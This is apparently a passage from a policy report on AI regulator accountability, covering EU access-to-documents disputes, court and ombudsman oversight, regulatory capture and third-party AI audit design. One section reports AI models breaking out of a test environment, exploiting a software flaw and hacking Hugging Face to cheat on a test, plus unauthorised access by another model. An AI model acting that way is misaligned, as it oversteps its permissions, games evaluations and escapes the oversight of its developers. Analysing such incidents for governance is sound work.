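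The decision changed nothing for Fanta because the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes. More than two and a half years after his request, the Commission was still referring him to the version X had edited. EU institutions are usually more cooperative. In 2025 they followed 89 per cent of the solutions the Ombudsman proposed during inquiries and 78 per cent of the suggestions made at the end, although these figures may not reflect how they treat formal recommendations in contested cases.

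The case also concerns how well the Commission oversees platforms. The Commission says it assesses platforms' redactions and that it did not contest X's. It has not shared its assessment, so neither Fanta nor the Ombudswoman could check whether it had let X remove too much.

### Access to AI Act files

In December 2024, while the X inquiry was under way, the Commission wrote the presumption into its access rules. The rules apply it to procedures under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act "and comparable administrative procedures". Privacy International objects that no court had recognised a presumption for either law. The rules do not name the AI Act, but the Commission could plausibly argue that AI Act cases are comparable. Under the 2026 procedural regulation, only the company under investigation has a right to see the file, and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings.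 If the presumption applies, anyone else who wants documents from the file has to prove an overriding public interest in disclosure without having read them.

The Ombudswoman's best argument would also be somewhat weaker under the AI Act. She relied on X's duty to publish the report that Fanta wanted, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish the full risk documentation they give the AI Office. An applicant would have a stronger case for material that a developer has already had to publish elsewhere, such as the safety framework required in California.

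Other parts of the procedural regulation favour the applicant. It bars the Commission from disclosing case documents only "in so far as" they contain confidential information, which suggests that the Commission should check individual passages. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. These steps are mainly meant to let an accused developer see the evidence, but the redacted versions could serve the public too. The steps also largely solve the problem of a company staying silent, which worried the Commission in the X case.

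The courts may settle the matter. Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission’s new access to documents rules* (2025) describes one action to annul parts of the rules, and Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reports another. Anjinho has declined to take a position on the rules themselves before a judgment. Meanwhile, applicants can ask for documents that the AI Office wrote itself, such as a decision to close a case, which should contain fewer business secrets than a developer's submissions. A refusal is also useful, because it must normally list the categories of documents that officials found.

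### Keeping less secret

Regulators have good reasons to withhold some things, but the reasons last for different lengths of time and call for different remedies.

| Reason for secrecy | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Redaction, with a reason for each cut | Companies tend to remove too much |
| Security | A public summary, with the full text going to a cleared committee | The public has to trust the committee |
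| Open investigation | Release on a fixed date or when the case closes | The information may come too late to be useful |

Söderlund explains that information is a trade secret under EU law only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A regulator can ask a company to show that every passage the company wants removed meets all three conditions. The test matters because the protection has no time limit. It also rules out most claims over the regulator's own records, since information such as the number of inspectors who worked on a case has little or no commercial value to a developer.

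Security can justify permanent secrecy. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is still dangerous after the regulator closes the file, and removing a few words may not make it safe to publish. The regulator can publish a summary that describes the weakness, its severity and whether the developer fixed it. Summaries would be easier to compare if regulators used common categories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office own a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements about safety, such as whether to count a model's refusal as evidence that it could have done the task. The office could then report how many developers made each choice without publishing their files.

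Secrecy to protect an investigation should end with the investigation. The Commission's access rules treat proceedings as ongoing until nobody can challenge the closing decision in court, which can add years. A fixed date for reviewing each file would prevent secrecy from continuing by default. More can be released as time passes, as happened after an organisation asked in April 2023 for the Commission trade department's papers on the draft AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the department first released ten of the 14 documents in full or in large part. It later widened access "given the passage of time", and the Ombudsman closed the inquiry as settled.

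When material can't be released at all, the remedy is to let a cleared committee read it. The procedural regulation already contains a workable model, though it was designed to benefit the accused company. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file unredacted, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. They may not pass anything on, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer within three years of the investigation's end. A few members of parliament and a technical adviser could work under similar terms.

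The committee also needs the right to choose which files it reads and to publish its conclusions, even when it can't publish the evidence. Otherwise the regulator could choose the files, and the members couldn't tell anyone if the selection was poor. The Ombudsman's office used these rights when it inspected X's report, which the public could not see. It published a reasoned criticism of the refusal to release the report without revealing its contents.

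### Secrecy and candour

The Commission also argued for secrecy in the X case on the grounds that disclosure would undermine the mutual trust between itself and the platforms and make companies and informants reluctant to cooperate. This worry is more serious for AI than for most industries, because a developer often knows about a problem long before any regulator does, and even a regulator with strong powers can compel an answer only if it knows what to ask.

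Anjinho thought the effect was unlikely because the law obliges platforms to supply information and the Commission can fine them if they don't. The AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the office sent formal requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. We can't tell from this episode whether the companies would have disclosed more under a firmer promise of secrecy.

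Her reply works less well for information that people volunteer. An engineer who wants to warn the AI Office about an unreported test result may keep quiet if the warning could become public. The office should protect the engineer's identity permanently, but it can still publish that it received a warning and what it did next.

Both sides are predicting how companies will behave, and neither cited a measurement. A regulator could gather some evidence by counting the voluntary reports it receives before and after it starts publishing summaries, although other changes would also affect the numbers. The argument about candour applies only to what companies and informants hand over, so it doesn't justify hiding a regulator's budget, backlog or explanation for closing a case.

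### What to publish each quarter

An AI regulator could publish the following within a month of the end of each quarter:

1. Its priorities for the year, with the reason for any change since the last quarter.
2. Technical and legal staff in post, vacancies, and spending against the budget.
3. Complaints received, accepted, rejected and still waiting, with the age of the oldest.
4. Investigations opened, closed and still open. Each should have a reference number, even if the company's name has to stay secret for now.
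5. Reasons for every decision to act and every decision to close a case without action.
6. The number of times it used each of its formal powers, including zeros.
7. Every meeting and substantive exchange with a regulated company or its lobbyists, at any level of seniority, with the date, the subject and a list of the documents received.
8. Requests for documents received, refused and answered late.
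9. A list of what it is withholding, with the ground for secrecy, the date of the next review and the name of any outside body that has seen the full version.

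## Making a regulator answer and face consequences

The next step is for a forum to question the regulator about these figures. As part of the European Commission, the AI Office answers to five kinds of forum:

| Forum | What it can demand | What it can impose | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Written answers, appearances before committees, a temporary inquiry | Criticism, or the resignation of the whole Commission | Three to six weeks for a written answer, about a year for an inquiry |
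| EU courts | The Commission's defence and any documents the judges order | Annulment of a decision, a changed fine, a ruling that the Commission unlawfully failed to act | About a year and a half, and longer after an appeal |
| European Ombudsman | Files, and testimony from officials | A published finding, a recommendation, a special report to Parliament | Several months to two years |
| European Court of Auditors | Any record it needs for an audit | Published findings and recommendations | About a year for a special report |
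| Budget authority (Parliament and the Council of member states) | Spending plans and accounts | Less money, money held in reserve, refusal to approve the accounts | A yearly cycle |

The European Parliament has few options between a reprimand and dismissal. The Commission must answer members' questions, but nothing happens if the answer is evasive. A committee of inquiry can't punish a witness who stays away, and it can't investigate facts that are before a court. No motion of censure has passed, although the Commission resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose a vote on one. Requiring a written response to every adverse finding would be a modest improvement. British ministers already do this by convention, within two months of a select committee's report.

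An ombudsman can investigate inaction that a court would not review, and can do so without waiting for a complaint. In December 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, began an inquiry into how the Commission handles complaints that member states have broken EU law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026). As in the X case, she can't order a remedy. After she issued findings on how the Commission prepares legislation, the Commission made promises that had "not dispelled the Ombudsman's doubts", the campaign group ClientEarth reports. The United States has no federal ombudsman of this kind. Inspectors general inside government departments do some of the same work, but the president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 at once.

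Audit offices also choose their own subjects. They usually start with a body's finances, but most can examine whether it does its job. New York State's comptroller did this with a city agency that enforces a law on hiring software. The European Court of Auditors could examine whether the AI Office has enough engineers and assigns them to the riskiest models.

Cutting the budget of a regulator that does too little leaves it able to do even less. It is usually better to withhold part of the money until the regulator produces a credible plan. Approval of past spending comes too late to correct much. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), its decision on the Ombudsman's accounts for 2024, is dated 29 April 2026. On that timetable, Parliament will review the AI Office's first months of enforcement in the spring of 2028.

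### Suing a regulator for doing nothing

Anyone who wants to sue the Commission for inaction must first formally ask it to act. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union then gives the Commission two months to define its position. If it doesn't, the applicant has another two months to go to court.

The Commission can usually end the case by replying. Even a poorly reasoned letter refusing to act counts as taking a position, and the applicant must then try to challenge the refusal under different rules. Private applicants must also show that they were entitled to a legal act addressed to them, or to one that concerned them directly and individually. Someone who wants the AI Office to fine OpenAI is asking for a decision addressed to OpenAI, so they would have to rely on the second ground.

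A regulator is also harder to hold to account when the law lets it choose whether to act. In the 1980s Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, asked the European Commission to take France to court over its import rules. The Court of Justice rejected Star Fruit's suit against the Commission in 1989, because the Commission may choose whether to bring such cases and a private company can't force it to. Under the AI Act, the Commission likewise "may" request information, evaluate a model or impose a fine.

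Suits do succeed when the law sets a specific task and a date. The Commission had to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides used outside farming by December 2013, but it missed the deadline. Sweden sued in 2014 and won in December 2015. Unlike Star Fruit, Sweden didn't have to show a special stake, because it is a member state. Even so, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, because the court could declare the failure unlawful but could not write the criteria itself.

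In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel federal agencies to take action that they have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but not when the law leaves the decision to the agency's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume this exception covers an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the states from using drugs for lethal injection that the agency had approved only for other purposes, and it had refused. The Court reasoned that an agency must weigh each case against the rest of its work and doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act.

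A plaintiff can overcome this presumption if Congress gave the agency guidelines on when to enforce. The Court left open whether a plaintiff could also overcome it by showing that the agency refused only because it believed it lacked jurisdiction, or that it had a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. In 2004 the Court added that a suit to compel action must concern a discrete step that the law requires. The Act doesn't cover state officials, so anyone who wants California's attorney general to enforce the state's AI law must rely on state law. California courts are also reluctant to direct prosecutions.

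The judges have a point, because a court sees one complaint, and an order to inspect one developer may take inspectors away from a more dangerous one. A legal duty to decide every serious complaint by a deadline and give reasons is easier to justify, because a judge can enforce it without choosing the regulator's priorities. EU data protection law comes close to this by letting people sue a national authority that doesn't handle their complaint or doesn't tell them within three months how it is progressing.

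The AI Act provides no comparable right against the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. But the Act doesn't entitle people or companies that use these routes to a reasoned decision.

### Why companies have an easier time in court

A company that receives a Commission decision can challenge it without proving any special interest. It has two months to sue, it has already seen the evidence against it, and it can usually afford good lawyers. In an AI Act case, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

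A company's court challenge to a regulator's decision can last more than a decade. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in October 2024, 15 years after the original decision.

An official who proposes a large fine can therefore expect years of litigation and perhaps a public defeat, but probably nobody will sue if the official drops the case. So it is safer to settle, ask for more information or pursue only the easiest cases, even for an official with no sympathy for the company. Judges also get a lopsided view of the regulator's work, because they see cases in which it may have gone too far but hardly any in which it did too little.

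Increasing the consequences regulators face for inaction would be better than weakening the right of appeal. Outsiders could, for example, review a random sample of closed cases. On appeal, the courts annulled Intel's fine because the Commission's analysis was flawed, and an AI developer wrongly ordered to withdraw a model could lose much of its business.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules for AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, including those built into the largest online platforms. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Restarting the period would stop a company from escaping a fine by stalling, but it would also let a slow regulator take most of a decade.

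### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures. Officials may also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

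The Office had a serious case waiting from July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

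Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. It has since sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In November the Commission sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

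So far, the only known action against the two companies has been to ask them questions, which is not yet evidence of failure. The AI Office needs the answers to decide whether to evaluate a model, and an early fine without solid evidence could collapse in court. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or bans. But the threat works only if companies believe the Office has the staff and political backing to carry it out.

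The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, little more than one for each company that received a request. It can draw on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, but the Office decides whether to use its powers.

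It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the Hugging Face breach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could put an accident in a company's own test outside the law. But it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that stem from development. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and the July breach involved both. The Commission would have a stronger case if the version involved was already on the market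 when the test took place.

A court will probably settle the point only if the Commission makes a binding decision and the company appeals. If the Office drops the matter without explanation, the public may never learn whether it thought the law was too narrow or the case too difficult.

Politicians have already complained about enforcement of the EU AI Act. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) covered criticism of its pace and resourcing, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. In November, two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter calling on EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity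 to verify claims about computing power and test results.

A letter doesn't oblige the Office to answer, but a parliamentary committee could put more pointed questions:

1. Does the Office think the Act covers the July breach, and what is its legal reasoning?
2. When did each company reply to its request, and which replies were incomplete?
3. Why did some developers receive no request? Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports the Commission's explanation that it had already been in close dialogue with them. What record did officials keep of that dialogue?
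4. What would lead the Office to evaluate a model itself, and how many evaluations could its staff carry out in a year?

### The Code of Practice inquiry

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has urged the Commission to fix what he called a loophole in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models (Bertuzzi, July 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Code is a set of guidelines, drawn up with industry, civil society and academics, that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances.

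The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudswoman, Anjinho. He argued that the exemption makes the law's transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). Anjinho opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

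In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to address the conflict over energy data and to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would make the Code generally valid across the EU.

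She closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The process took about 11 months from the complaint, quicker than most lawsuits, and required the Commission to deal with an outsider's questions about its reasoning. But an elected legislator who had followed the Act from the start had no more power over its application than any other complainant.

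The Commission could also use its argument about energy, that it can judge the Code only as a whole, to answer someone who objects to a weak clause on safety testing. The drafters have no duty to defend the clause before Parliament, so there might be no one who has to justify it.

### Ireland's data protection regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a longer record of alleged under-enforcement. Since 2018 it has led the EU's privacy cases against Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and others, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The commission disputed how its critics counted cases.

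In May 2021 the European Parliament voted 541 to 1, with 151 abstentions, to ask the Commission to begin infringement proceedings against Ireland. The Commission didn't, and under the Star Fruit ruling campaigners couldn't force it to. The Council for Civil Liberties then complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not monitoring Ireland properly. The complaint had a modest effect. In early 2023 the Commission agreed to ask all national data protection authorities for an overview, every two months, of their large cross-border investigations.

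The other national regulators had more influence. They can object to a draft Irish decision, and if the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, issues a binding ruling. The Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the Board intervened, it fined the company €225 million in September 2021. In a later case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed no fine. The Board required one, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. When the Board told it to investigate Meta further, the Irish regulator challenged the order in court and lost in January 2025.

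Ireland has since imposed more in privacy fines than any other EU country, and its defenders can argue that careful procedure takes time when every large decision ends in court. The regulator can't collect a fine until the Irish courts have confirmed it or dealt with the appeal, so companies keep their advantage in court even after they are fined. Still, the delays were serious enough that the EU passed a law in 2025 generally limiting cross-border investigations to 15 months. The law applies from April 2027, nearly nine years after the privacy rules took effect.

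The AI Office is the only enforcer for general-purpose models, and it has no equivalent of the Data Protection Board above it. The national officials on the AI Board can advise it but can't overrule it. Requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on an alert from the scientific panel would partly make up for this.

### Testing institutes without enforcement powers

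Some government bodies test advanced AI models but do not regulate their developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. Both test models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can fine a company or stop a release.

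In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question ministers and the institute's staff. The National Audit Office can examine what the institute achieves with its money, and the public can request information under freedom-of-information law. In the United States, CAISI can face similar scrutiny from congressional committees, the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress.

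They can fairly ask either institute which models it tested, how long it had to test them, what the developer refused to show it, whom it warned and whether anyone acted on the warning, but not why the institute failed to stop a dangerous model. The answers are likely to have gaps, since developers provide much of the information in confidence and some of it would help an attacker.

Voluntary access also gives developers leverage over the institutes. A company that dislikes a critical report can make the next test harder to arrange, and an institute's staff know this when they write. A forum should therefore ask how many access requests each developer granted, limited or refused. If it finds that an institute warned a developer about a serious flaw and the developer released the model unchanged, it should put its remaining questions to ministers, who decided to rely on voluntary cooperation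 and can propose a law to replace it.

### Interference and capture

Any power to hold a regulator to account can also be used to pressure it. A politician who can cut the budget, replace the director and summon officials to explain a live case can protect a favoured company without giving an order, because officials will understand what the politician wants. The risk is especially serious with AI because governments buy from the companies they regulate, compete for their investment and may care what their chatbots tell voters. A government that controls the regulator could threaten a developer with an inspection to get those answers changed, and present the threat as democratic accountability.

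The AI Office is exposed to trade pressure because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A commissioner may have respectable reasons to postpone a fine during trade talks, but those reasons are unrelated to whether a model is safe.

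The opposite worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies have a great deal at stake in each decision, while the public's interest is spread over millions of people who pay little attention. Companies can gain influence without bribery, because they supply the technical knowledge, hire the regulator's best staff and threaten to sue over decisions they dislike. Keeping politicians out of the regulator's decisions can then make capture worse, because it removes the only other people with the power to push back.

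There are signs of this risk in Europe. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the outside organisations that write technical standards to support the AI Act. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* reports an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Four civil society groups allege a conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The envoy promotes the use of AI and doesn't enforce the Act, and the inquiry is not a finding against him. In Ireland, the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners in 2025. Someone with that background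 may know where to look for violations, but people who complain about Meta have reason to worry.

The usual way to guard against political interference is to require a regulator to explain its decisions to politicians but not to take instructions from them. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German state governments could not supervise data protection authorities, because those authorities had to be completely independent. But it accepted that a parliament could help appoint their leaders, define their powers and require reports. An AI regulator could work in the same way. Ministers would publish general priorities in writing, nobody could give the regulator instructions about a particular company, and a committee could question it about a case once the case had closed. A director with a fixed term, who could be dismissed only for serious misconduct, would find it easier to refuse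 an improper request.

A formula can set a regulator's funding. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. This makes it harder for a hostile minister to underfund the regulator, although a regulator that depends on the industry's profits may not want to reduce them. Waiting periods before staff can join a developer also help protect against regulatory capture, but if they are long and the regulator's pay is low, good engineers may not apply.

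Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy for capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take a company to court. A company would then gain less by winning over the regulator, since the group could bring the case itself. But companies might capture the group as well, or the group might block every reasonable settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want groups to compete for the role, so that a rival can replace one that has grown too close to the companies.

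Most of that would need new legislation, and companies would resist sharing their secrets with campaigners. As a smaller step, experts from several countries' regulators could review a random tenth of the AI Office's closed cases each year and publish how many they would have pursued further. They would see the files in confidence, and neither the Commission nor the developers should choose or pay the experts.

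## Commissioning an audit that others can rely on

The AI Office has only 36 people to evaluate models, so it will probably have to rely on private auditors, and other regulators are likely to do the same. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and usually also decides what the audit covers, which standard it uses, what access the auditor gets and who reads the report. A bad choice about any of these can make the result worthless to an outsider, but most bad choices show in the report.

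### What to audit, and against what

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor could test whether a new model gives such help. It could instead examine the developer's process, for example by checking whether the safety team's results reached the executive who approved the release. Or it could check whether the developer did everything its framework requires.

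Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but only for the version tested. Findings about a process stay valid longer because procedures change more slowly than models, although a company can follow a sensible procedure and still miss a dangerous ability. Compliance with the company's own framework is the easiest to define because the company has already written the criteria, but a company with an undemanding framework will pass.

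In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for examining the company as a whole. (Several of them work for organisations that could sell such audits.) They warn of "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part gives a false impression of the rest. An auditor may clear the public chatbot and never see an internal research model with wider permissions. A developer may loosen a filter after the audit, changing how the product behaves without changing the model. Or the product may be well defended while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

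Auditing a whole company is slow and expensive, and a narrow audit is respectable if its conclusion is equally narrow. A report that covers only one model but praises the whole company is a warning sign. A good report gives the exact version and settings audited, lists what the auditor left out and why, and specifies which later changes would invalidate the conclusion.

The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, which leaves laws, industry practice and the company's own promises. Anyone can read the promises, but nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The client can address this by asking the auditor to check both whether the company kept to its framework and whether the framework meets a named outside standard, such as the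 EU's Code of Practice.

The auditor should choose its own tests, because a developer will tend to suggest ones it has already passed. The auditor should also write down the pass mark before seeing any results, or it may adjust the criteria to fit them. If a report measures a company against "industry best practice" without naming a document, or gives scores without a pass mark, the standard was probably weak.

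### Access and the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor could have found out. Each level adds to the access given at the previous one.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can establish | What it can miss |
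|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks. Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, the ability to switch safety filters on and off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
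| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months. Some of the model's internal outputs, samples of logs, records of computing use, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective use of test results, and whether staff followed policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years. The internals of every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
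| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Tamper-evident records from the hardware up, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised hardware supply chains |

The difference between the first two levels matters most for anyone commissioning an audit now. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. It could report that it reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

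Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In January 2026, audits had reached only the lowest level of this scale, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, including the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 if companies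 invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both achievable during 2027.

Readers can often work out the level even when a report doesn't state it. If the phrase "the company informed us" keeps appearing, the audit is probably AAL-1, whatever the report is called. The report should also list any requests for access that the company refused. Financial auditors qualify or withhold their opinion when a client denies them evidence, and AI auditors can do the same.

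### The developers' case for caution

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, wants a more limited role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal safety work. An assessor might confirm the developer's tests, try to break the safeguards with its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

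The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and it describes developers as deciding when to bring assessors in and how thorough their assessments are. It notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Without agreed technical standards, results from different assessors are also hard to compare. Repeating a test exactly may require access to trade secrets, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it.

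These are good reasons to vet auditors and control where they work, but they don't justify letting the developer decide what is "necessary", because it could then keep the auditor away from the most embarrassing evidence. Lawyers and accountants already read the secrets of rival companies before a merger, in closed data rooms and under strict confidentiality terms. An audit contract can use the same methods. It can also let the auditor ask for anything relevant, require the company to put any objection in writing, and send disputes to a mediator whom neither side controls.

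### Choosing the auditor

An auditor needs both technical skill and independence, which can be hard to combine in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Many other experts hold shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they examine, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People who recently left the company could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

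That is a sensible compromise for a scarce specialist, but disclosure warns the reader about a motive without removing it. A shareholder shouldn't run a test that determines whether a model goes on sale.

An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with four possible clients can hardly stay below that unless it also does other work, but it can at least publish the percentage. The audit report should also name the auditor, since some developers have used evaluators without identifying them. A lead auditor who has to sign the findings is also likely to be more careful.

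Even a skilled auditor with no shares in the company has a reason to please it if the company decides who gets next year's contract. A field experiment in India measured how much this incentive can distort audits and tested a remedy.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

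Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The changes came as a package:

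1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

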